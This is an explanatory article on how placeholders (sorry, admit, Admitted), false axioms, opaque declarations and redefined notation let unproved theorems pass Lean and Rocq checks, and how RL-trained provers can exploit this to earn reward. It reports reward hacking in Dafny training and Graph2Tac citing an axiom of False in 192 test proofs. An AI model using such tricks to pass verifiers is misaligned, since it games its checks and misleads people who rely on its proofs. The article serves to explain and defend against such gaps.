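# Placeholder proofs and declared axioms in reinforcement-learning theorem provers

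## Proof assistants, proof checking and reinforcement learning

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checking every step of the proofs. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are widely used. Mathematicians use them to build libraries of checked results, and engineers use them to prove that software meets its specification. Writing these proofs is slow, and Tan (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that published software projects often needed three to ten times as much proof as code.

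Researchers have therefore trained language models, called provers, to write the proofs. An early one was GPT-f, which Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever presented in 2020. Many later provers improve by reinforcement learning. The model makes attempts, a program gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A prover's score comes from the proof assistant, so the reward depends on what the proof assistant checks and which part of its output the scoring program reads.

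### One theorem from source text to environment

The small Lean theorem below follows an example in the "Tactics" chapter of the introductory textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, but uses different names.

```
theorem triple (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : a ∧ b ∧ a := by
  apply And.intro
  exact ha
  apply And.intro
  exact hb
  exact ha
```

The statement means that if `ha` is a proof of proposition a and `hb` is a proof of proposition b, then "a and b and a" holds. The word `by` starts a proof by tactics, which are commands that build a proof step by step by transforming the current goal.

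Lean works through a file one command at a time, and a whole theorem is one command. According to *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of the official Lean Language Reference, the parser first turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator then translates the tree into a much simpler core language, filling in whatever the user left implicit. In the core language, a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is a term (an expression) of that type.

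When the elaborator reaches `by`, it runs the tactics. At the start there is one goal, a ∧ b ∧ a, which Lean reads as "a, and also (b and a)". `And.intro` is the rule that builds a proof of a conjunction from proofs of its two halves, so `apply And.intro` replaces the goal with two smaller ones, a and b ∧ a. The line `exact ha` closes the goal a with the proof already at hand. The second `apply And.intro` splits b ∧ a into b and a, and the last two lines close them. No goals remain, and the tactics have assembled this term:

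```
fun a b ha hb => ⟨ha, hb, ha⟩
```

The term is a function that takes the two propositions and their proofs and returns the three proofs in the right order. A shorter tactic script can produce the same term.

The elaborator now passes the term to the kernel, the small trusted part of Lean that checks finished proof terms. The kernel checks that the term has the type the theorem states, without running tactics or searching. Wojciech Nawrocki, answering Murrills's (2023) question *What is the kernel, really?*, said that the elaborator infers types and the kernel only checks them. If the check succeeds, Lean adds `triple` to the environment, the list of declarations it has accepted so far, and later commands can use the theorem by name.

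This division is the main reason for trusting machine-checked proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that a tactic can be as complicated as its programmer likes because it still has to produce a term in the kernel's language. According to *Tactic Proofs* in the Lean Language Reference, a bug in a tactic should at worst lead to a confusing error message. The guarantee is weaker against hostile code, because Lean lets users extend almost every part of the system, and a file can contain programs that try to add unchecked declarations to the environment. Lean's developers offer a separate tool that rechecks the stored declarations with the kernel.

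### Errors and warnings

Lean logs messages as it processes a file. The Lean Language Reference's *Interacting with Lean* defines three severities for these messages: information when there is no problem, warning for a potential problem, and error for a definite problem.

Errors can arise at every stage. A missing bracket stops the parser, a tactic that does not fit its goal fails during elaboration, and the kernel can reject a term. If someone deletes the last line of `triple`, one goal is still open when the tactics end, and Lean reports an error that lists it. If they replace that line with `sorry`, a placeholder command that closes a goal without proving it, Lean adds the theorem to the environment and issues only a warning that the declaration uses `sorry`.

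After most errors, Lean continues processing the file so that the user can see what else is wrong with it. Where it could not elaborate part of a term, it inserts its own `sorry`, which the developers call synthetic. According to Lean's documentation page *Utilities for creating and recognizing sorry*, Lean omits the usual warning for a synthetic `sorry` because it assumes the log already contains an error. A program that checks only for the `sorry` warning will therefore miss these placeholders. It must also check for errors, which works only if the error reached the log.

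### Compiling, proving and assuming

It is natural to think that a proof either compiles in Lean or it does not, and Tan gives this as a reason why theorem proving suits language models so well. But the word "compiles" can run together three questions:

- Did Lean process the file without reporting an error?
- Did the kernel accept a proof of this particular theorem?
- On what assumptions does that proof rest?

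Compiling is the weakest of these, since it applies to the file as a whole and even an empty file compiles. A program can also report success when Lean has found an error. In an example from *Basic Usage*, part of the documentation of a Python interface to Lean, the program sends Lean a line of nonsense and prints that the command succeeded. It counts as a success because Lean received the line and replied, even though the reply contained an error message.

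Kernel acceptance of a theorem means that a declaration with the right name and statement has entered the environment. A clean compilation usually indicates this, but not always. In *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, Zhu (2025) posted a few lines of Lean 4.9.0 code presented as a proof of `False`, the proposition that has no proof. His editor showed no error or warning, although by his account the theorem had never entered the environment. The statement also needs checking, since a file may contain a valid proof of an easier theorem than the one the user asked for.

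When the kernel accepts a proof, it has established that the theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Internally, Lean replaces every `sorry`, and every hole in an incomplete proof, with an axiom called `sorryAx` that can prove anything. If `triple` relied on a lemma from another file whose proof ended in `sorry`, the kernel would still accept `triple`. The editor would accept it too. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* notes that the two blue check marks beside a proved theorem appear even when something it depends on is unfinished.

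The command `#print axioms triple` lists every axiom that the theorem uses, directly or through other results. For the complete proof above, the list is empty. For most Lean mathematics, it contains some of three standard axioms, which are harmless. If the list contains `sorryAx`, there is a gap in the proof of the theorem or of a result it uses.

How much of this checking a user needs depends on who wrote the proof. *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. That seems the right category for a model in training, even though a language model need not intend anything, because reinforcement learning tries many outputs and reinforces the ones that score, whatever the reason they scored.

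### How a prover earns its reward

A prover can write a proof in two ways. In tactic-by-tactic generation, the model receives the current goals and proposes a single tactic. Lean runs it and returns the new goals, while a search program keeps a tree of the positions reached and chooses which one to extend. In whole-proof generation, the model writes the entire proof in one pass, often after a long stretch of informal reasoning, and Lean compiles the result. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) lists several recent provers that use Lean during training to judge whole proofs.

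Whole-proof generation gives the model more freedom than tactic-by-tactic search. A search program that handles one tactic at a time can reject `sorry` before Lean runs it. A whole proof is free text, so the model can also write extra lemmas, declare axioms or change Lean's settings unless something stops it.

Either way, a separate program has to turn Lean's output into a numerical reward. Some of these programs get that output through the Kimina Lean Server, a service that compiles many proofs in parallel. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) describes the server as returning whether the compilation succeeded, any error messages and whether it detected `sorry`. LeanInteract, the Python interface mentioned above, returns the messages with their severities and a list of the `sorry`s found in the submitted code. Researchers use this output to define an acceptance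 rule, the exact condition under which the program counts a proof as correct and gives the reward. The rule could be "no errors" or the stricter "no errors and no `sorry`", which is essentially what Vamshi and Yang use to guide their proof search.

Published descriptions of training can be brief about what counts as a verified proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek, got some unproved theorems past its checks in 2025. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that each proof in training earned a reward of 1 "if verified as correct" and 0 otherwise. In each iteration the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems, or 8,192 in total. Nobody can read that many, so in practice the reward depends entirely on what the program accepts as verified.

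After scoring, the training algorithm adjusts the model to make it more likely to produce text like the rewarded proofs. DeepSeek's algorithm does this by comparing candidate proofs of the same theorem. In a related method, expert iteration, researchers add the accepted proofs to a dataset and train the next version of the model on it. Under both methods, a wrongly accepted proof affects training in the same way as a real one.

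Finer-grained rewards do not obviously help with placeholders. Kim and Yun score individual tactics as well as the whole proof, so a failed attempt can still earn some credit for the steps before its first error. But when a whole proof passes, every tactic in it gets the full score of 1, so a placeholder that let the proof pass would get that score too.

Reward hacking is the behaviour of a trained system that earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. It can happen even when a formal verifier does the scoring. Tan trained models to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Much of this gain came from exploiting weak specifications, which a program could satisfy without doing what the task intended. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks, a new run that let the model revise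 its answers raised the pass rate on the cleaned set from 9.7% to 31.1%. Placeholders and axioms create a different problem, because the statement to be proved can be exactly right while the proof is missing.

### Legitimate commands that prove nothing

People need Lean to accept files that contain `sorry`. A mathematician working on a long proof will often write down the main steps first, put `sorry` under each one, and check that the steps together imply the theorem before filling them in. Provers work this way too. To prepare training data, Ren and colleagues had a general-purpose model break hard theorems into intermediate claims, each ending in `sorry`, and then had a smaller prover work on the claims separately. That method would not work if Lean rejected every file with a placeholder.

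Axioms also have legitimate uses. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* mentions trying out the consequences of an idea before spending the time to prove it. However, Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest of its logic. In a short example from the chapter, the first line declares as an axiom that `False` holds, and the second uses it to prove that 2 = 5. The file compiles, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof, because 2 = 5 follows from the axiom. Lean reports no error and, unlike with `sorry`, no warning. A training program that only looked for errors would give this proof a reward of 1, and would give the same reward for any other theorem, true or false, that a model "proved" with a single `sorry`.

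## What sorry, admit, Admitted, axiom and opaque do

Lean accepts both a theorem with a missing proof and a theorem derived from a false axiom, but it records them differently. The commands for leaving things out are ordinary tools for human users, and each has a different effect on the logic.

### Placeholders in Lean

Mathlib's *Control flow*, a manual page for users of Lean's main mathematical library, groups `sorry` with the tactics that should not appear in a final proof but can help along the way:

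```
theorem sum_check : 847 + 153 = 1000 := by
  sorry
```

This statement is true and easy to prove, but the file contains no proof of it. The axiom behind `sorry`, `sorryAx`, can prove anything because of its type, which ajay-k-nair and Gupta have Lean print in their *Lean 4 (Meta)programming Cookbook*:

```
sorryAx.{u} (α : Sort u) (synthetic : Bool) : α
```

`sorryAx` has the type of a function that takes a type α and a true-or-false flag and returns a member of α. `Sort u` covers all of Lean's types, including propositions, and a member of a proposition is a proof of it. So `sorryAx (847 + 153 = 1000) false` is a proof of that equation, and `sorryAx False false` is a proof of `False`. The kernel accepts both terms because they are correctly typed.

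Lean has a second tactic, `admit`, that does the same thing as `sorry`. Carneiro (2022), in *Dropping 'admit'*, called it a holdover from Coq and proposed removing it, since anyone who wanted it back could define it in one line as another name for `sorry`. He expected that most newcomers did not know it existed and noted that some editors highlighted `sorry` in red but not `admit`. Lean kept the tactic. Mathlib also has `stop`, which discards the rest of a proof. A search for the word "sorry" in a file will miss both `admit` and `stop`.

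The flag in `sorryAx` is false for a `sorry` that the user wrote and true for a synthetic one, which Lean inserted after an error. Lean does not warn about synthetic placeholders. It relies only on a convention among programmers, which Lean's developers state in the documentation for the function that builds these terms: the calling code "should ensure that there is an associated error logged".

Quite a few tactics can insert synthetic placeholders. The `admitGoal` function in Lean's tactic framework fills a goal with `sorry` and marks the `sorry` as synthetic unless the programmer chooses otherwise. When error recovery is on, the `cases` tactic, which splits a proof into cases, admits any cases it could not solve. This lets a person see every problem in a proof at once. Inside `first`, which tries several tactics in turn until one works, recovery would make a failed attempt look like a success,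 so Lean lets programmers switch it off there. `apply?`, which searches the library for lemmas that fit the goal, can also close a goal with `sorry`, and this became important in 2025.

Lean can also insert placeholders that the user did not write. Version 4.16, from February 2025, added the debugging option `debug.proofAsSorry`. According to the Lean (2025) release notes, this option makes Lean ignore the proofs of theorems and replace them with `sorry`.

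### Unfinished proofs in Rocq

In Rocq, a user who wants to skip a goal has to take two steps:

```
Theorem add_zero : forall n : nat, n + 0 = n.
Proof. admit. Admitted.
```

The tactic `admit`, also available as `give_up`, removes the goal from view without solving it. A finished proof normally ends in `Qed`, which sends the proof term to the kernel and adds the theorem to the environment if the term passes. After `admit` the term is incomplete, so `Qed` fails with the error "Attempt to save an incomplete proof". Coq's *Proof mode*, a chapter of the Rocq manual, gives `Admitted` as the way to close such a proof. `Admitted` abandons the proof and declares the original statement as an axiom. `Abort` cancels the proof and adds nothing to the environment.

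A Rocq script with a gap ends in `Admitted`, whereas a Lean proof with a gap can look complete unless the reader checks its body. But Rocq still compiles the file, so a scoring program that checks only for errors will accept incomplete proofs in both systems.

Rocq's `Admitted` adds only the theorem itself as an axiom, so nothing false follows from it if the theorem is true. Lean's `sorryAx` covers every statement, including false ones, but Lean limits the damage by recording which theorems use it. According to an answer in *How to leave a goal unfinished in Coq*, `Admitted` also discards the partial proof, so a theorem with one small case missing becomes an axiom just like a theorem that nobody tried to prove. Lean keeps the finished parts of the term and puts `sorryAx` only where the gap is.

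Rocq's `admit` used to behave more like Lean's. In Coq 8.4 it created a new axiom, and only from version 8.5 did it merely set the goal aside. Coq's developers supplied a small compatibility file for older scripts:

```
Axiom proof_admitted : False.
Ltac admit := clear; abstract case proof_admitted.
```

The axiom supplies a proof of `False`. Case analysis on `False` leaves no cases to prove, so the new `admit` closes any goal immediately. A proof that uses it can end in `Qed` because the kernel accepts the term as complete. The developers kept these lines in a separate file so that nobody would load an inconsistent axiom by accident. The answer on unfinished goals suggests a similar trick for keeping a partial proof, an axiom named `cheating` with the type `forall A, A`, which is more or less `sorryAx` under another name. `Qed` at the end of a proof is therefore good evidence that the script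 has no goals left over, but it does not rule out an assumption used as a placeholder.

In Rocq, `Axiom`, `Conjecture` and `Parameter` are synonyms. Each adds a name with a stated type and accepts, without proof, that something of that type exists. The manual recommends `Axiom` and `Conjecture` for propositions and `Parameter` for objects such as an unspecified set, but Rocq doesn't enforce this and will accept `Parameter bad : False.` as readily as an axiom with the same content. Later proofs can use a `Conjecture` as a fact, even though a conjecture in ordinary mathematics is a statement that nobody has proved yet.

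`Hypothesis` and `Variable` look similar but belong inside a section, a marked-off part of a file. When the section closes, Rocq turns each of these assumptions into an explicit premise of every theorem that depends on it, so readers can see the condition in the theorem's statement. Outside a section, the two commands would act as local axioms, but by default Rocq stops with an error instead.

### How an assumption spreads

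A placeholder affects more than the theorem in which someone wrote it. In the next example the first theorem is false and has no proof, and the second uses it:

```
theorem helper (n : Nat) : n = n + 1 := by sorry
theorem main_result : 5 = 6 := helper 5
```

Lean warns about `helper` but not about `main_result`, whose proof term is just `helper 5` and contains no `sorry`. Once `helper` is in the environment, `helper 5` is a proof of 5 = 5 + 1. The kernel checks `main_result` against the stated type of `helper` and does not recheck how `helper` was added. Later theorems could depend on `main_result`, directly or through other theorems, without containing `sorry` or triggering the warning.

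It is normally good that Lean does not recheck a lemma each time someone uses it, since Mathlib would be unusable if it did. But this also means that a theorem's text and warnings are not enough to tell whether its proof is complete.

Human users ran into hidden placeholders long before anyone trained a prover on Lean 4. In *detecting sorry*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard (2018) asked about one on the Lean community's chat forum. His definition of an affine scheme, a basic object of algebraic geometry, depended on a `sorry` a few definitions down. He had expected his editor to show this, but neither printing the definition nor asking for its type revealed it. Patrick Massot replied that building the whole project would report the placeholder, and Gabriel Ebner suggested `#print axioms`, which worked.

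Three days later Buzzard was back with a case where it did not:

```
definition foo : ℕ → ℕ := sorry
structure bar := (baz : ℕ → ℕ) (H : baz = foo)
```

A structure is a type whose members are bundles of data. A member of `bar` is a function `baz` together with a proof that `baz` equals `foo`. Since `foo` was unfinished, Buzzard considered `bar` unfinished too, but Lean reported that `bar` used no axioms. Mario Carneiro found that asking Lean about `bar.mk` instead gave the right answer. `bar.mk` is the constructor, the function that assembles a member of the structure from its parts, and `foo` appears in its type but not in the type of `bar`.

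Buzzard wanted to find his `sorry`, but his case still has the two features that matter for machine-written proofs. The gap was several steps away from what he cared about, and the first tools he tried did not check that far. His case also involved a definition, which can be unfinished even when every theorem about it has a good proof.

Lean cannot prove, as a theorem, that a particular proof uses no forbidden axiom. *Can you prove that a proof doesn't use a specific axiom?* (2026) explains that dependence on an axiom is a property of the proof term's syntax, which a proposition inside Lean cannot refer to. To check this, a program outside the logic has to read the stored terms and follow every reference down to the axioms.

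### What follows from one false axiom

The earlier proof of 2 = 5 assumed `False` outright, which few people would do by accident. But a false axiom can look quite reasonable:

```
axiom sub_then_add (a b : Nat) : a - b + b = a
theorem anything (P : Prop) : P :=
  absurd (sub_then_add 0 1) (by decide)
```

Under the axiom, subtracting b from a and then adding b gives a. This holds for the integers, but `Nat` is the type of natural numbers, which has no negative members, so Lean's subtraction on it stops at zero. So 0 - 1 is 0, and 0 - 1 + 1 is 1. With 0 for a and 1 for b, the axiom therefore gives 1 = 0. The tactic `decide` works out the arithmetic and proves that 1 is not 0. `absurd` then takes a proof of a statement and a proof of its negation, and returns a proof of anything.

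The proposition P in the second line is arbitrary, so anyone can replace it with an open problem and get a "proof" of that problem. The same proof works for the problem's negation.

Sometimes an axiom is harmless alone but conflicts with something else, and testing it on small numbers would never expose the problem. The Lean Language Reference gives an example about functions on lists. In some programming languages, a function that works for lists of every type cannot look at the type of the elements. It can reverse the list or drop some items, but it must treat numbers and strings alike. So applying such a function and then changing each element gives the same result as changing the elements first.

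This principle leads to a contradiction when stated as an axiom in Lean. Lean's classical logic permits a function that returns the empty list if the elements are natural numbers and otherwise returns the list unchanged. Suppose a list has one element that is not a number, and a rule turns that element into 42. If the rule is applied first, the function receives a list of numbers and returns the empty list. If the function is applied first, it leaves the list unchanged, and the rule then produces a list containing 42. The axiom implies that these two results are equal, which is false. Someone who read only the axiom would probably find it plausible.

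Even a true axiom can be useless as a proof. A model could declare the target theorem as an axiom under a different name, then prove the target by citing it. If the target is true, the axiom doesn't make the logic inconsistent, but the file still contains no argument for the theorem.

Lean restricts axioms only when they are part of a program that has to run. It cannot generate code for a value that exists only by assumption, so the user must mark such a definition `noncomputable`. This safeguard does not apply to theorems, because proofs do not run and the compiler ignores them.

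### Lean's standard axioms

A ban on all axioms would reject a great deal of good mathematics, because Lean itself relies on three:

- `propext : (a ↔ b) → a = b` covers propositions. If a and b each imply the other, they are equal, so one can replace the other anywhere. For instance, "P or `False`" is equal to P.
- `Quot.sound : r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b` covers quotients. Given a relation r on some type, Lean can form a new type in which related elements should count as the same, and the axiom guarantees that they really are equal there. Lean Forward's teaching notes mention the integers and the real numbers as types that Lean's users construct this way.
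- `Classical.choice : Nonempty α → α` covers existence. From a proof that α has at least one member, it produces a member, with no indication of which one.

Choice is the only one of the three axioms that produces data. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* says that it "magically produces" data from a proposition that only asserts that the data exist, and this is another case where the user must write `noncomputable`. Diaconescu's theorem shows that choice and the two extensionality principles (that equivalent propositions are equal, and that functions with equal values are equal) together imply that every proposition is either true or false. Lean's *Init.Classical* contains this derivation. A proof that begins "either P holds or it does not" therefore usually depends on all three axioms, even if its author never thought about choice.

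Lean's developers describe the three axioms as known to be consistent. When Ho (2024) asked for a citable source in *Consistency of choice + fun ext + prop ext axioms*, Alex Best recommended Carneiro's master's thesis on Lean's type theory.

The axioms used depend on the proof as well as the theorem. *Examples of distinct "axiom sets"* (Colboubrani, March 2025) collects small examples of the possible combinations, including three proofs that 1 + 1 = 2. The proof by `rfl`, which has Lean compute both sides and compare them, used no axioms. The proof by `norm_num`, an arithmetic tactic from Mathlib, used `propext`. The proof by `native_decide`, which compiles the calculation and runs it as an ordinary program, used an axiom called `Lean.ofReduceBool`.

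`Lean.ofReduceBool` is one of three further axioms, with `Lean.ofReduceNat` and `Lean.trustCompiler`, that concern the compiler. They are mathematically trivial, but Lean uses them to mark proofs that depend on the correctness of the whole compiler, which is far larger than the kernel. In the current edition of the manual, `native_decide` instead creates a new axiom for each use, with its own name and exact statement, so a reader can see which claim rests on the compiler. `sorryAx` brings the number of standard axioms to seven, so "uses only Lean's built-in axioms" is a poor test of a proof, because a proof by `sorry` would pass it. Mathlib allows only `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`.

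### Is opaque a loophole?

The keyword `opaque` looks suspicious, because a user can declare something with it and give no value:

```
opaque secret : Nat
opaque bad : False
```

According to *Definitions*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, the type of an opaque constant must be inhabited, meaning it has at least one member. If the user gives no value, the elaborator looks for a known member of the type and fills it in. A Japanese guide by lean-ja shows this with `opaque some_string : String`, which compiles and evaluates to the empty string. The guide's next example uses a newly defined structure for which Lean has no known member, and Lean gives an error.

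`opaque` by itself cannot prove a false theorem. An `opaque` declaration needs a member of its type, and `False`, like any proposition without a proof, has none. A user can write `opaque fact : 2 = 2 := rfl`, but `rfl` is a proof of 2 = 2, so this amounts to a theorem. To get `False` from `opaque`, someone would have to supply the member by other means, such as `sorry` or a false axiom, and the gap in the proof would then come from the `sorry` or the axiom.

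Someone who learned Lean 3 or Rocq could reasonably expect `opaque` to declare an axiom, which may partly explain the suspicion. Lean 3 had a keyword `constant` that declared a name of any type with no value, and Lean's *Declarations* for that version lists `axiom` as an alternative syntax for it. Someone could assume `false` with either word. Rocq's `Parameter` still works this way. Lean 4 at first kept `constant` but required the type to have a member, and later renamed the keyword `opaque`.

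The constant is opaque because the kernel never replaces it with its value. Rocq uses the word in a related sense for theorems that end in `Qed`. The kernel has checked their proofs in full, but later proofs cannot unfold them.

Things are different when the task asks for a definition. Suppose that a model has to write a function that sorts a list of numbers, and answers with this:

```
opaque sortList : List Nat → List Nat
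```

Lean accepts `opaque sortList : List Nat → List Nat` with no error, warning or axiom, because the type is right and has a member, such as the function that returns the empty list for every input. If the model had written `def sortList : List Nat → List Nat := sorry`, Lean would have given a warning and recorded `sorryAx`. Checking the list of axioms can therefore reveal a gap in a proof, but not a definition that has no useful content.

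Declaring `sortList` as `opaque` fails if the model must also prove that it returns its input in order, because the kernel will not unfold `sortList` and almost nothing can be proved about it. The declaration succeeds if the task asks only for a definition of the right type, but so would an ordinary `def` that always returns the empty list. A reader can see what that `def` does, whereas the `opaque` line shows only a name and a type.

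Running the function does not fully solve the problem, because an attribute called `implemented_by` makes the compiler call another function in place of an opaque constant. A program could then sort every test list correctly even though the logic contains no information about sorting. lean-ja's guide notes that one can prove facts about an opaque value by trusting the compiler, but the proof then depends on a compiler axiom.

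### When two sorrys were equal

Unfinished definitions caused another problem until Lean 4.16, released in early 2025. In Lean, the proof `rfl` shows that two terms are equal if they are definitionally equal, meaning that they become the same when the kernel computes them. Every `sorry` of a given type used to be the same term, so `rfl` could prove that two unrelated numbers were equal if both were defined as `sorry`. Lean's developers called results like this "fake" theorems about stubbed-out definitions.

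Lean 4.16 made it harder to prove them by making each `sorry` different from the others. The release notes give this example, which worked before and now fails:

```
example : (sorry : Nat) = sorry := rfl
```

The change left `sorryAx` unchanged. To fill a gap of type α, Lean used to take a member of α directly from the axiom. Now it takes a function from tags to α from the axiom and applies it to a tag unique to that `sorry`. Because two placeholders carry different tags, the kernel cannot show that the function gives the same result for both.

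Some fake theorems survive. The release notes include one that still succeeds:

```
def f (n : Nat) : Nat := sorry
example : f 0 = f 1 := rfl
```

In `def f (n : Nat) : Nat := sorry`, the `sorry` stands for a single unknown number that does not depend on `n`, so `f 0` and `f 1` are equal and `rfl` proves it. If the user moves the parameter to the right of the colon and writes `def f : (n : Nat) → Nat := sorry`, the placeholder stands for an unknown function instead. That function may have different values at 0 and 1, so the proof by `rfl` fails. The two definitions look almost interchangeable, and many users would not expect the choice to affect which theorems they can prove.

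The developers also made an exception for the placeholders that Lean inserts after elaboration errors. Those can still be equal to each other, because making them unique tended to cause a series of confusing further errors.

Even with this change, `sorry` closes every goal that it closed before. Any two proofs of the same proposition are equal in Lean, so the change matters only for data such as numbers and functions. This affects provers that work on partly written projects. A prover that receives a file with the first version of `f` can prove `f 0 = f 1` without writing `sorry` in its own output, and the theorem will probably become false once someone fills in the definition.

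## Placeholder checks in learned provers before May 2025

If the project a prover works on already contains a false axiom, the prover can cite that axiom instead of writing its own placeholder. This happened in the tests of Graph2Tac, a prover for Rocq (Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues, 2024).

### An axiom of False in the test packages

Graph2Tac is a neural network that proposes one tactic at a time while a search program looks for a complete proof. It learned from human proofs, without reinforcement learning, so a bad proof could affect its benchmark score but earned no reward. For each goal, the network picks a tactic seen in training and fills in the arguments from the local hypotheses and from the definitions and theorems in the environment. It can also use lemmas absent from its training data, because it computes a vector for each new definition from its structure. The researchers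 therefore tested it on whole packages kept out of training.

After running the benchmark, they discovered that three of the test packages contained inconsistent axioms. The one in the package *tlc* mattered most:

```
Axiom skip_axiom : False.
```

Placeholder axioms such as `skip_axiom` help people during development and are not meant for finished theorems, but a prover can use `skip_axiom` as a lemma to finish any proof. The main version of Graph2Tac used it to prove 192 of the 500 *tlc* theorems in the test (38.4%).

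Other versions used `skip_axiom` far less. One that also received the names of definitions used it 5 times, and one that gave every new definition a random vector instead of a computed one used it 25 times. The training data may explain part of the difference. It included the package *quickchick*, which has its own axiom of `False`, called `ignore_generator_proofs`. A network that ignores names computes the same vector for two axioms with the same structure, so anything it had learned about `ignore_generator_proofs` could carry over to `skip_axiom`. This can't be the whole explanation, because the version with random vectors also used `skip_axiom`.

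The *haskell* package contained an unfinished definition:

```
Definition undefined {a : Type} : a. Admitted.
```

Like Lean's `sorryAx`, this axiom provides a member of every type. Three versions of Graph2Tac used it in proofs of 3, 8 and 13 theorems, respectively. In the third package, *hott*, the axiom gave a member to a type that has none, and the main version of Graph2Tac used that axiom 9 times.

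Blaauwbroek and colleagues left *tlc* out of their main comparison. On that package the main version had done much better than the version with names, mostly because of the axiom. They also compared the solvers on *tlc* after excluding, for all solvers, every theorem that any of them had proved with the axiom. The headline result, 26.1% of theorems proved against 17.4% without the new treatment of definitions, excludes *tlc*.

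Graph2Tac could not write `Admitted` or `Axiom` itself, because it produced only tactics and these are commands. Searching its proofs for the two words would have found nothing. Rocq's kernel would have accepted a proof that used `skip_axiom`, but the command `Print Assumptions`, which lists what a theorem depends on, would have shown it. Jason Rute, one of the paper's authors, later wrote that the team had not taken care to check for it.

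### Checking one tactic at a time

A program that runs one tactic at a time can reject a `sorry` immediately. Pantograph is an interface that lets other programs run Lean proofs step by step. During a search, it rejects any tactic that creates a `sorry` or an unsafe definition, and it checks for both again when the proof is finished. Its developer, Leni Aniva, explained this design in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum in April and May 2025.

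Eric Wieser, who had worked on Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof, asked whether Pantograph would catch this:

```
theorem foo : 1 = 0 := by
  let rec bar : 1 = 0 := by apply?
  exact bar
```

The gap is inside the local definition `bar`, and the last line looks like an ordinary use of a proved fact. Aniva replied with a short script that did nearly the same thing in steps. It set the goal 1 = 0, introduced 1 = 0 again as an intermediate claim, and tried `apply?` on that claim. Pantograph rejected the `apply?`.

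The test at each step must check for placeholders specifically. A partial proof term contains holes that later tactics will fill, and Aniva pointed out that these become a problem only when someone declares the proof complete. A checker that rejected every hole would stop legitimate proofs after the first tactic.

Step-by-step checking takes extra work when a model writes a whole proof at once. When Rute asked whether Pantograph could check proofs that DeepSeek had published, Aniva said someone would first have to parse the text into a tree of steps.

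A placeholder check also depends on how it is implemented. Many researchers send code to Lean through the REPL (read-eval-print loop), which has a tactic mode for single steps and a command mode for whole declarations. According to Auguste Poiroux in the same discussion, its maintainers had recently fixed bugs in tactic mode that were similar to accepting a wrong `apply?` proof. By then, tactic mode reported Wieser's example as incomplete. Command mode more or less passed on the messages a user would see in an editor, so a program that used it relied on Lean's messages.

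### AlphaProof

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It searches over possible proof steps in Lean, and each verified proof reinforces its language model (Google DeepMind, 2024). According to the supplement to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), the model sampled six tactics at a time, and its training data consisted of pairs of a proof state and a tactic. If the checker had accepted `sorry`, the model could have learned to use that tactic whenever it was stuck.

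AlphaProof's training could have helped to expose the mistake of accepting placeholders. The system learned from millions of problems that another model had translated into Lean. Many translations were probably false as stated, and the supplement gives a disproof rate of 50%, which suggests that AlphaProof spent about half its attempts trying to prove the negation. An accepted placeholder can prove a statement as easily as its negation, so proofs of both would have been a sign that something was wrong.

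AlphaProof could also write in one place outside the proof. Olympiad problems often ask for "all real numbers such that…", so it had to find the answer as well as prove it correct. In Wieser (2024), *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a forum thread about the announcement, Floris van Doorn guessed that the Lean statement had a blank on one side of an equation. Wieser confirmed this and said the team had used "some elaborator tricks" to stop AlphaProof from filling the blank with something that changed the equation's type. The precaution concerns the meaning of the statement, but the danger is similar, because a valid proof might otherwise not answer the original question.

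Van Doorn noticed that the published solution to Problem 2 begins by induction on the number 12, written as `(10)+2`. The base case contains all the substance of the proof, and the induction step is trivial. No person would write this, but it is valid, and Lean accepts it. A search free to try such steps will also try invalid shortcuts if the model proposes them and the checker accepts them.

Two participants in the 2025 discussion thought AlphaProof's developers had listed the axioms. A user called RexWang wrote that AlphaProof's solution to Problem 1 used `#print axioms`, and Thomas Zhu gave AlphaProof as an example of a project whose claims of correctness rested on that command. This evidence is second-hand, and the six sample proofs in the supplement, which solve other problems, have no axiom listing. A listing beside the olympiad proofs would show that those proofs had no placeholders,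 but not what AlphaProof's training program had checked across millions of attempts.

In 2025, Wieser recommended replaying a proof through the kernel and checking its axioms. He did not consider the absence of a `sorry` warning a trustworthy test.

### What a whole file lets a model do

Most open-weight Lean provers of 2024 and 2025 wrote whole proofs. Pantograph can process whole files, but Aniva warned against using this feature on unfiltered model output because the model could add new axioms.

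A file can change what a theorem means without declaring an axiom. In an example written by hand, David Xu redefined the notation `Real.sqrt` before a theorem to mean the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The statement 2 = `Real.sqrt` 2 then had a one-word proof, `rfl`, that depended on no axioms. Detecting this requires comparing the theorem with the original statement, as the tool SafeVerify does.

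Banning all declarations would also block useful lemmas. Frederick Pu noted that some models were learning to state and prove lemmas before the main theorem, much as people do. A checker for such models has to reject axioms but still allow lemmas.

A model that writes the whole file can declare an axiom before the theorem and cite it in the proof. When the program supplies the statement and the model only continues from there, any axiom the model declares comes after the theorem, so the proof can't use it.

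### DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 completes the code after a fixed theorem statement, and Lean then checks the result (Xin, Ren et al., 2024). Reinforcement learning used about 4,500 theorems, with 32 candidate proofs for each. The reward was all-or-nothing, as it later was for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and the paper describes it as accurate but sparse.

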